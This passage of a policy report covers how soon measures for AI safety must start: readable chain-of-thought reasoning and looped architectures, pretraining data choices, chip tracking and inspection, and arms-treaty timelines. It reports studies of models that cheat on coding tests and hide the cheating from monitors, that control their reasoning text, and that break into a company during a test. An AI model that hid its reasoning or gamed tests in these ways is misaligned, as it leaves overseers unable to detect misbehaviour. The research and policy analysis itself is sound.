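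A measure can still be worth starting after its latest start date has passed. The early forecasts may be wrong, and a three-year project that starts now would be ready at the end of 2029, in time if automation comes in 2030 or later. The early forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a slowdown could delay automation. A narrow slowdown may not delay it much, however. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power allocated to them fell by a further 59% in a week. Researchers moved much of that computing power to other models, and OpenAI calculated that this offset about 85% of the fall.

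## Can developers still choose designs that people can inspect?

Before starting a large training run, which can occupy thousands of chips for months, a developer settles the model's architecture, the text it will learn from and the way it will reason. The developer can change only some of these choices afterwards, and they affect how much anyone can later find out about what the model is doing and why. That knowledge is very useful if alignment is moderately difficult or hard, and much less useful if it is easy.

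### How a way of building AI becomes entrenched

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist Brian Arthur, explains how a technology's early lead can become permanent. Suppose people choose one after another between technologies A and B. Each new user makes a technology more useful to the next, because more people write tools for it and learn to repair it. Someone who naturally prefers A gets a + r·nA from choosing A and b + r·nB from choosing B, where a is larger than b, nA and nB are the numbers of earlier users of each technology, and r is the benefit each earlier user adds.

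This person switches to B once B's lead, nB − nA, exceeds (a − b)/r. If the preference for A, a − b, is worth 10 and each user adds r = 0.1, the switch comes once the lead passes 100 users. After that everybody chooses B, and its lead can only grow. Arthur showed that if people with different preferences arrive in random order, one technology is certain to win eventually. Which one wins depends on chance, and it may be the one with less long-run potential.

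In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that something similar happens in AI, where research ideas often win because they suit the available chips and software. Researchers had the main algorithms for training neural networks by the late 1980s, but the networks took off only around 2012, after people moved them onto graphics chips designed for video games. Hooker compares a Google team that used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network to recognise cats with another team that managed the same task a year later with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Chip designers have since tuned their products to the networks that succeeded, so an unusual design starts at a disadvantage whatever its merits.

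Yet AI developers have changed course quickly at least twice. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of today's language models. Recurrent networks, which read text one word after another, were the standard at the time, and Google had rebuilt its translation service around them only the year before. Within about three years, transformers had replaced them in most language work. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, spread even faster. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and by the following February DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic all had their own.

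Hooker's argument explains these changes quite well. Transformers do many calculations at once, which is what graphics chips are good at, and the reasoning models were ordinary transformers with further training. Companies could therefore adopt clearly better models without replacing their chips. They have no such incentive to adopt a design that is easier to inspect, because it usually means accepting a weaker model or a larger bill, but they do have an incentive to adopt one that is harder to inspect if it saves computing power. The main lock-in risk is therefore that companies could abandon inspectable designs within months and then find it very expensive to go back.

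### Reasoning in readable text

A reasoning model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working on a problem, before it answers. A standard transformer writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it runs once through a stack of layers, from bottom to top. It can send the top layer's results back to the bottom only by writing a token and reading it again. If a problem takes more steps in a row than the stack allows, the model has to write down intermediate results, which people can read.

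Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called reading a model's chain of thought a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety, but warned that it is "not a panacea". The group included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

An incident in July 2026 showed how useful it can be to read a model's reasoning. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. Investigators also used the agents' written reasoning to reconstruct what had happened.

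Developers can ruin the chain of thought as evidence by training on it. Baker and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, showed this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, using a model that was learning to write code and sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the task. A weaker model monitoring it caught 95% of the common cheats when it could read the chain of thought, and 60% when it saw only the coding model's actions. The researchers then trained one version with rewards only for passing the tests, and another that was also penalized whenever the monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. A little training with the penalty made the model behave better. With more, it still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer showed it, and the monitor caught almost none of the cheating.

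The obvious precaution is to keep the reasoning text away from whatever assigns the rewards. This has little downside but is easy to get wrong. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control, examined one such mistake in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. During some of the training of recent OpenAI models, the language models that scored the results saw the reasoning. OpenAI concluded that this did no clear damage, and the reviewer mostly agreed.

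A model could also reason without words. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao and colleagues (2024) had a small model use its final internal state, a long list of numbers, directly as its next input instead of writing a token and reading it back. On a test of logical planning, it got 97% of the answers right in about 14 steps, while the same model reasoning in text got 77.5% right in 49 steps. On school mathematics it did worse than the text version, with 34.1% right against 42.9%. Davies and Bearman know of no confirmed case of a frontier model that reasons this way.

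The looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers several times before it writes anything, is a more modest step in the same direction. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. If those results hold for frontier models, a developer who stays with the standard design needs two to ten times as much computing power for the same performance. Kahn reported that OpenAI had used loops in part of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. The company has still not categorically confirmed the design, according to Davies and Bearman.

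Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, questioned whether looping hides a model's reasoning at all. This doubt has some merit, because three passes through 20 layers do about as much unseen work as 60 ordinary layers, which are also hard to read. But a developer can raise the number of passes from three to a hundred far more easily than it can add thousands of layers. Several of the experts who spoke to Kahn worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about rivals copying the technique and taking it further.

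### What happened to Astra's reasoning

Astra is harder to monitor than the models before it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "a substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. In OpenAI's tests, a model does a task and a monitor then tries to work out something about how it did so, such as whether a hint influenced the answer. Monitors did worse when reading Astra's reasoning than when reading that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote at length.

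Astra can also control its reasoning text much better than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Researchers test this with arbitrary instructions, such as telling a model to think about a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model with this ability might be able to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning text, although OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

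In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented the models' lack of control as a safety benefit. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gave GPT-5.4 Thinking's control rate as 0.3% and reported that reinforcement learning weakened control by more than a factor of ten. The 0.3% came from longer stretches of reasoning, which are harder to control, so it is not directly comparable with Astra's 60.9%. But Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, so a developer who had planned around the March result would have been wrong by September.

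Reading a model's reasoning is also less useful if the model can do difficult tasks without writing any. Gould and Ward (2026), in *Think Fast*, tested models on more than 30,000 questions without letting them reason in writing. They measured ability by how long a person would need for the tasks that a model gets right half the time. This time had doubled about once a year for six years, reaching just over 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. In June they forecast that it could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Three months later OpenAI wrote that the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra suggested a roughly tenfold increase. If the starting point was close to 3 minutes, Astra had already passed the forecast for 2030. The comparison is rough, because the institute may have measured the time differently.

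OpenAI is still investigating the causes. It was fairly confident that its training had put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning text, and quite confident that changes in architecture did not explain Astra's greater control. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reported that Tomek Korbak, lead author of the 2025 warning and now at OpenAI, also attributed the fall to rising capability. But OpenAI's statement about architecture covers only control over the text. The company also found that control had risen along with the ability to work without written reasoning, and one would expect looping to improve that ability.

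The cause determines what a developer can still choose. If loops are responsible, a company can keep readable reasoning by avoiding loops and paying for the extra computing power. But if models on any architecture write less as they become more capable, avoiding loops only delays the loss of readable reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on LessWrong, quotes him as saying that the ability to rely on monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

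Developers can also gain some monitorability by using smaller models that think for longer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (December 2025) found that a small model that thinks for a long time can match a larger one that thinks briefly, and that the small model is easier to monitor. It uses more computing power for each answer, which the paper calls a monitorability tax. The paper also found that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time had not meaningfully reduced monitorability on average. Monitorability had fallen on some tasks where models could manage with less reasoning, which in hindsight looks like an early sign of the problem with Astra.

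### What goes into the pretraining data

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. What it learns at this stage is hard to remove. Developers can later train it to withhold certain knowledge, but a modest amount of further training often brings that knowledge back.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text relevant to biological weapons from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. When the researchers then tried to teach the models this material, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it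 in the prompt.

Pretraining data can also affect how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on different amounts of text about AI systems. Adding documents about misaligned AI raised the models' misalignment scores, while adding documents about AI behaving well cut them from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects without removing them. Nobody has published the same experiment on a frontier model, though OpenAI lists the composition of the pretraining data among the things it improved to make Astra better aligned.

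If a developer decides midway through a training run that it should have left something out of the data, it can start again or wait for the next generation of models. Starting again may cost most of what the first attempt cost. Filtering also takes preparation, since someone has to decide what counts as harmful text and build a classifier to find it among trillions of tokens.

Some of these decisions depend on how hard alignment is. One is whether to train models on text about how companies test and monitor AI systems. A model that has never read this text might be worse at recognising a test, which would make test results more trustworthy. But it would also know less about alignment research, which developers hope to use AI for. Leaving the text out makes more sense the more likely it is that models are hiding something. A developer who isn't sure could label the relevant documents now and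 decide later whether to remove them. Labelling costs little compared with a training run, and it shortens the lead time of the expensive step, as early chip design did in the earlier example.

### Designs built for inspection

Some researchers want to make the network itself readable. An ordinary network is hard to interpret partly because each unit connects to thousands of others and takes part in many unrelated tasks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with nearly all the connections forced to zero. They then looked for the smallest part of each model, called a circuit, that could still do a simple task, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text in a computer program. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers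 could trace how some of them worked from start to finish.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and use as ordinary models of equal ability. At that rate, a training run that now costs $100 million would cost at least $10 billion. As a less expensive option, they suggest training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and linking the two, so that people can study the ordinary model through the readable sparse one. Companies could do this without giving up their existing designs.

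*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* describes a less drastic change, in which a model varies how much computing power it uses on each token. This is meant to push more of its reasoning into the text. The results are preliminary, come from a small volunteer project with little computing power, and do not establish how much ability the model would lose.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use the theories to answer questions and give each answer a probability. Scientists could use it for research. A company could also use it to estimate how likely an ordinary AI agent's proposed action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high.

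The 2025 paper is a research plan, so it doesn't measure how much ability the proposed design would sacrifice. Companies might not want such a system, since much of the money in AI now comes from agents. Someone could also turn a good enough question-answerer into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and then doing it. Companies could keep their agents if they used the system to check them. But the system would probably have to understand the world about as well as the agents do, or it might miss the danger, and nobody has shown that the design can achieve this.

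### What would show the window closing

Davies and Bearman list five conditions that must all hold for chain-of-thought monitoring to work, and propose something developers could report about each. Evidence on all five already exists, mostly from OpenAI's tests of Astra.

| Condition | What developers would report | Evidence by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes out its reasoning, and has to for hard problems | Access for outside experts to the raw reasoning, and details of the architecture | Apollo Research tested Astra with its reasoning visible but had no such access to GPT-5.6 Sol |
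| People can read the reasoning | A score for legibility | Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, but still legible |
| The reasoning reflects what the model did | Scores on tests of faithfulness | On some health questions, information that testers had added changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave other grounds |
| A monitor notices harmful behavior | The share of harmful behavior it misses | A sensitive monitor that saw everything Astra did missed almost no sabotage in tests, but OpenAI's regular system sometimes rated it as less urgent than it was |
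| Reading the reasoning adds something to watching the actions | The gap between monitors with and without the reasoning | Reading the reasoning still helped a good deal, but less with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol |

Between them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reported on all five conditions, but none of the three reports on all five. Some of the measurements are easy to make. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a prompt that any capable language model can use to score reasoning for legibility and for coverage, which is whether the text includes the steps that lead to the answer.

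These measures need a trained model, and by then the developer has already paid to train it. Redwood Research proposes an earlier indicator, opaque serial depth, which is roughly the longest chain of calculation a model can carry out without writing anything readable. For example, using invented numbers, a standard model with 100 layers has a depth of about 100. If it loops ten times through 40 of those layers, its depth is 60 + 400 = 460. People can calculate this from the architecture and training plan before training begins, as Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* points out.

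Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report this depth for all their near-frontier models, including prototypes they never release, and to have outsiders verify it. Prototypes matter because companies lose less by stopping work on an opaque design early in its development. The proposal also asks roughly what share of research staff and computing power goes to such designs. That share would be a direct sign of lock-in in Arthur's sense, as would a second frontier developer adopting loops or chip companies designing products around them.

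Losing readable reasoning would matter less if people had another way to see what a model is doing. OpenAI is working on methods that examine a model's internal activity while it runs, but admits real uncertainty about whether these and its other efforts will be enough. Money spent on keeping reasoning readable will have brought little benefit if alignment proves easy, but otherwise it will help preserve evidence that developers currently have no proven way to replace.

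OpenAI says it will not let monitoring degrade further "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. It added in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. But the system card gave no figure for the limit, so outsiders cannot hold the company to it. OpenAI also released Astra after measuring the decline, and drew considerable criticism for doing so. Davies and Bearman conclude from this that reputational damage may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

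Competition is the main reason. If loops save as much computing power as the studies suggest, a company that gives them up alone will pay several times as much as its rivals for the same performance. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, replying to Pachocki, urged him to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical specifications. Companies could agree on such a standard more easily while few of them depend on loops than after several have rebuilt their software, and perhaps their chips, around them.

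## Which tools for governing compute must be built years ahead?

An industry standard against opaque designs would hold only if outsiders could check whether each company was following it. Laws and treaties on AI training also depend on such checks. Most proposals for checking compliance start with the chips, because training a frontier model requires a great many of them.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) explains why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large-scale training is hard to hide because it uses thousands of chips in buildings that draw a lot of electricity. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, but they can't stop people from copying an algorithm once it leaks. Officials can also count chips and work out how much computing they can do. Production depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs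 most AI chips, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan made over 90% of the world's advanced chips in 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. *Building the Pause Button* (2025), a proposal from PauseAI, which campaigns for a worldwide halt to frontier training, examines where in this supply chain governments could track chips or cut them off.

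How much control a government needs depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, it may need almost none. If alignment is moderately hard, the government may want to check that companies follow safety rules, and if it is very hard, the government may need to know that nobody is training a frontier model. The tools are much the same in each case, but some take months to set up and others take years.

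### Records of who owns the chips

A chip registry lists which chips exist, who owns them and where they are. The manufacturer can enter each chip's serial number at the factory, and owners can report every resale. An inspector needs this list to tell whether chips are missing, so all the other tools work better with a registry.

A government could have a registry of new chips running within months, because manufacturers already know their customers. Registering old chips would be harder, since Epoch AI could not trace the owners of millions of them.

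Huizenga's June text for the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department record the location and current user of every advanced chip sold abroad, and require companies to supply the information. It would not require the department to keep this record. Rehman thinks it should, because the record could later help verify a treaty. The text also exempts chips inside the United States. That makes sense for a law against smuggling, but American companies do much of their frontier training at home, so the record would omit many of the chips that matter most for alignment.

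### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A chip can give evidence of where it is by answering a signal quickly. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shenzhen takes at least 26 milliseconds. If the reply comes back in 5 milliseconds, the chip is not in Shenzhen. A smuggler can slow the reply down, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot speed it up. To cheat, the smuggler would have to extract the secret key and put it in a device near the server.

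Chip companies and their critics disagree about whether chip tracking is ready to use. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, noted that developers had already demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100 chips, and independent experts told Reuters that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the necessary technology. Trade groups wanted proof that the method worked at global scale before the law required it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replied that nobody can test a system at global scale without deploying it.

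Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Bill Foster, a congressman and co-sponsor of the Act, said the company's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays a report from MIT Technology Review. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

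Nvidia's later actions are better evidence. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers install on their servers to report the condition and location of their chips. NVIDIA (2026) presented it in May as a way for customers to see and optimise large fleets of processors. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that the software was a weak defence against smuggling because it was voluntary and operators could decline to use it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* later reported that cloud companies in the region had to enrol if they wanted official partner status. On 30 November, with its chief executive due before Congress that week, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United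 States.

It took about a year to go from a new product to a partial mandate, under heavy political pressure. Wide coverage will take longer. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 processors, about 0.5% of Epoch's count of frontier chips. Nvidia has not announced penalties for refusing. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it has also not given a start date or explained exactly how it will check locations during audits.

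The Chip Security Act would write this kind of checking into law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland reported that the Act is due to be included in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Huizenga's version lets the Commerce Department choose among methods, including inspections at the customer's site, sworn statements by trusted companies that all their chips are accounted for, and timed location signals. The department could also waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and its other powers could not solve the problem.

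If the Act becomes law at the end of 2026, Huizenga's deadlines fall at the end of 2027 for basic checks and about the end of 2030 for stronger ones. Rehman wants the public to press the department to move much faster.

### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors visit a site to confirm that the listed chips are there and that nobody has added others. A paper check is easy to cheat. In one smuggling case described in the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and attach labels.

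An inspector can avoid this problem by choosing chips at random and having each one sign a random number, instead of reading its label. Suppose a company has declared 100,000 chips and moved 5% elsewhere. An inspector who tests 90 has a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1% have been moved, the inspector must test about 460 for the same chance. Random selection helps only if the company has no time to bring the chips back, so visits must also come at short notice. Rehman complains that the Act asks only for "periodic" inspections, whereas nuclear inspectors also make unannounced ones.

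Inspection needs no new technology, and a government that agreed to it could let inspectors in almost at once. Hiring and training enough inspectors takes time, as does getting permission to enter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, has so few resources that Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* called stopping smugglers almost impossible. Nvidia plans to visit sites itself after delivery, but it would be checking its own customers. Neither the bureau nor Nvidia can inspect a data centre that nobody has reported. Large sites are hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies, so the greater worry is a company that spreads its chips over many small ones.

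### Proving what a chip has been used for

A list of chips in a building does not show who is using them or for what. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without importing any, and the Commerce Department introduced rules against such remote access on 19 November. To check compliance with a limit on training, inspectors would need to know what calculations the chips had done.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to detect hidden training runs. During training, each chip would occasionally save a hash, a short code calculated from the numbers that make up the model. Any change to the model changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the model from the hash. The developer would keep full records of every large training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. Inspectors would read the hashes from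 a random sample of chips and ask the developer for the records that explain them. They would then rerun short stretches of the recorded training, on computers that both sides trusted, to check that each saved copy led to the next. A hash that no record explains would be evidence of a hidden run.

Because the evidence stays on the chips, inspectors could discover a forbidden run months after it ended. They would also need to check only a sample of the chips. If a company used a tenth of its chips for the hidden run and each of those chips saved a fingerprint, inspectors who checked 44 chips at random would detect the run with 99% probability.

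There are several practical problems. Large training runs are not exactly repeatable, because thousands of chips round numbers and combine results in slightly different orders each time. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small differences, and a cheater could try to hide violations within that tolerance. Shavit's proposal also predates reasoning models. Developers now spend a lot of computing power having models attempt tasks and rewarding the successes, which looks much more like ordinary customer use than older training did. The fingerprints are also useless if the chips' owner can alter the firmware, the built-in software that records them.

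Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence partly addresses the firmware problem. It uses cryptography to check that a processor is running approved firmware, by comparing it with reference records for each version, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*. The remaining work is mostly research. Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, identified six largely independent ways to check compliance, using features built into chips, separate devices attached to them, and people, such as whistleblowers. They found that some of the technology did not exist yet or had never been tested against a determined attacker. Harack, Trager, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology,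 though verifying some would take years of work.

Fingerprinting could still arrive sooner than new hardware. If it works as a firmware update, owners can install it on chips they already have, and the lead time is however long it takes to do the research and persuade owners to install it.

### Security functions built into chips

The slowest tool to build is the secure processor and tamper-proof enclosure described at the start. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, 2025) sets out the fullest version. Its "guarantee processor" would monitor the main chip and check its activity against a set of rules. The rules could require only that it keep a log, or they could block the chip from joining a training run above an agreed size.

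The authorities could change the rules later by sending the processor a signed update. A government could therefore have the hardware built now and decide what the hardware should enforce after learning more about alignment. If alignment turned out to be easy, the government could leave the rules at their mildest setting.

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Petrie and Aarne compare designs that range from firmware changes to custom hardware. They focus on an "interlock", which gives the guarantee processor direct access to the paths along which data reaches the main chip, making the guarantee hard for an owner to bypass. They thought companies could deploy such mechanisms by 2027. Late in 2026, Nvidia's two newest chip generations can prove their identity and the state of their firmware, but Fleet Intelligence only monitors chips and, as Jacobs notes,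 cannot switch them off. If engineers began a full design at the start of 2027, Scher and Thiergart's estimate of two to five years implies that secure chips would be available in quantity between 2029 and 2032.

American law is unlikely to speed this up soon. Huizenga's bill explicitly does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, although the department would have to study ways to prevent tampering. Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year, under which advanced chips would need a valid licence to connect.

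### How fast new chips would replace old ones

A function built into new chips does not cover chips that companies already own. Suppose the world's installed computing power grows by a factor of g each year, no old chips retire, and every new chip has the function from some date on. After k years, the old chips make up g⁻ᵏ of the total, so the covered share is 1 − g⁻ᵏ. If computing power doubles every year, the covered share is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.

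Recent growth has been faster than that. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the total computing power of the world's AI chips had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or doubled roughly every seven months.

| Yearly growth in computing power | Covered after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 33% | 56% | 70% |
| 2 times | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
| 3.3 times (Epoch's estimate) | 70% | 91% | 97% |

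These years come on top of the design cycle. If companies start designing the chip at the beginning of 2027 and take two years, coverage would reach 91% at the beginning of 2031 with growth continuing at 3.3 times a year, or 75% with growth slowing to doubling each year. That date is nearly three years after OpenAI's target for an automated researcher.

Percentages understate the problem because the stock of chips grows so fast. During the two years of design, the stock of chips without the function would grow by a factor of 3.3², or about 11. In 2031 those chips would be only 9% of the total, but they would still have 11 times as much computing power as all the AI chips in the world at the start of 2027. Starting a year later would raise that to 36 times. A treaty would therefore have to deal with the old chips separately, perhaps by gathering them at a few inspected sites, which would require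 knowing where they are.

Slowing AI development would also slow the replacement. If governments limited chip production so that computing power grew by only 50% a year, coverage would be 70% after three years instead of 97%. A government that expects to restrict chip production in an emergency therefore has a reason to get the function into chips before imposing the restriction.

### Ways around the controls

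Someone with physical possession of a chip has time to attack it. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto, Berrios and colleagues used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from server processors designed to protect them, and showed that an attacker could use this to undermine the protections on Nvidia's AI chips too. Defenders of built-in controls reply that a frontier run needs thousands of chips, so the attack must be cheap, repeatable and invisible to an inspector who picks chips at random. Huizenga's text would rightly have the Commerce Department estimate the cost of defeating each method at scale. But a state could afford far more than a smuggler, so hardware good enough for export control may not be good enough for a treaty.

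Companies object on privacy grounds because they do not want outsiders to learn how they train their models, and governments because they do not want a foreign power to have a map of their data centres. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied there were any. Some of these privacy problems are solvable. A timed signal can show which country a chip is in without giving its address, and Shavit's fingerprints reveal nothing about the model. It's harder to decide who should be able to change the rules on a guarantee processor. Whoever signs the updates could use them to disable a rival's computers, so neither China nor the United States is likely to accept the other holding the key. Sastry and colleagues warn of the same danger of concentrated power, and recommend limiting controls to very large amounts of compute.

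Better algorithms weaken any limit based on the number of chips. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 4,400 in three years. Chip controls therefore cannot prevent people from getting a known capability for long. They work better against the first system of a new kind, because leading developers combine efficiency gains with all the chips they can get. That first system is also the most dangerous one if alignment is hard. The rules would still need tightening as algorithms improved, and old chips without controls would become more useful every year.

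Smuggled and foreign chips limit coverage from the start. CSIS cites estimates that more than a million Nvidia chips, designed with reduced performance to satisfy export rules, have reached China through grey markets since 2022, and that Huawei allegedly obtained over two million chips from TSMC through front companies. Huawei also sells its own AI chips. American law cannot require the function in those chips, though a treaty that included China could. If a tenth of new computing power came from chips without the function, coverage after two years of 3.3-fold annual growth would be 82% instead of 91%, and it could never pass 90%.

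### Tools that are worth having anyway

Several of these tools are useful even to people who do not care about alignment. Registries, location checks and inspections all help the United States enforce its export controls, which is why a sharply divided committee could pass the Act unanimously. They also help companies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites a report that Alphabet tracks the location of its own AI chips to guard against theft. Secure hardware could protect AI companies' models from theft by spies. If alignment proves easy, a government that paid for any of these tools would have wasted only part of the money.

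A tool built for export control does not automatically suit a treaty. The Act's checks send their results to one government and do not cover chips inside the United States. Extending a registry to domestic chips would be cheap now and cost more later, so it is the obvious first addition.

Proof of what a chip has been used for has fewer such buyers. A company might want it to show customers or regulators that it had trained a model as it claimed, but smuggling can be stopped without it, and most data centre owners do not want to explain their work to anyone. Developing this kind of proof also needs years of research. It is therefore the least likely of the five tools to exist when a government wants it, unless somebody funds the research for that purpose now.

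## When must negotiations on an AI treaty begin?

Chip registries and secure hardware could help enforce a limit on AI training, but governments have to agree to the limit first. If alignment is easy, governments may never need an international limit. If it is hard, the United States and China may both have to stop, and neither is likely to do so unless the other makes a promise that can be checked. Such promises take a long time to negotiate. Among the well-known agreements below, the quickest took two years from the start of talks to taking legal effect, and the slowest took 17.

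How late talks can begin depends on when the treaty's limits must take effect. The end of 2029 is a reasonable date to plan for the limits, since it is later than OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher and far earlier than the expert panel's median forecast for AGI. It also fits AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did not act.

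### How long past agreements took

The last column of the table subtracts the time each agreement took from 31 December 2029.

| Agreement | Talks opened | Text signed | In force | Total time | Latest start for end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 31 October 1958 | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 | 4 years 11 months | January 2025 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 17 August 1965 | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 4 years 6 months | June 2025 |
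| SALT I (first US-Soviet limits on long-range missiles) | 17 November 1969 | 26 May 1972 | 3 October 1972 | 2 years 10 months | February 2027 |
| INF Treaty (intermediate-range missiles) | 30 November 1981 | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 | 6 years 6 months | June 2023 |
| START I (cuts in long-range nuclear weapons) | 29 June 1982 | 31 July 1991 | 5 December 1994 | 12 years 5 months | July 2017 |
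| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | 17 years 1 month | November 2012 |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | 1 December 1986 | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 | 2 years 1 month | November 2027 |
| SALT II | November 1972 | 18 June 1979 | Never | None | None |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | January 1994 | 24 September 1996 | Not yet | None | None |
| Verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention | January 1995 | Never (talks collapsed in 2001) | Never | None | None |

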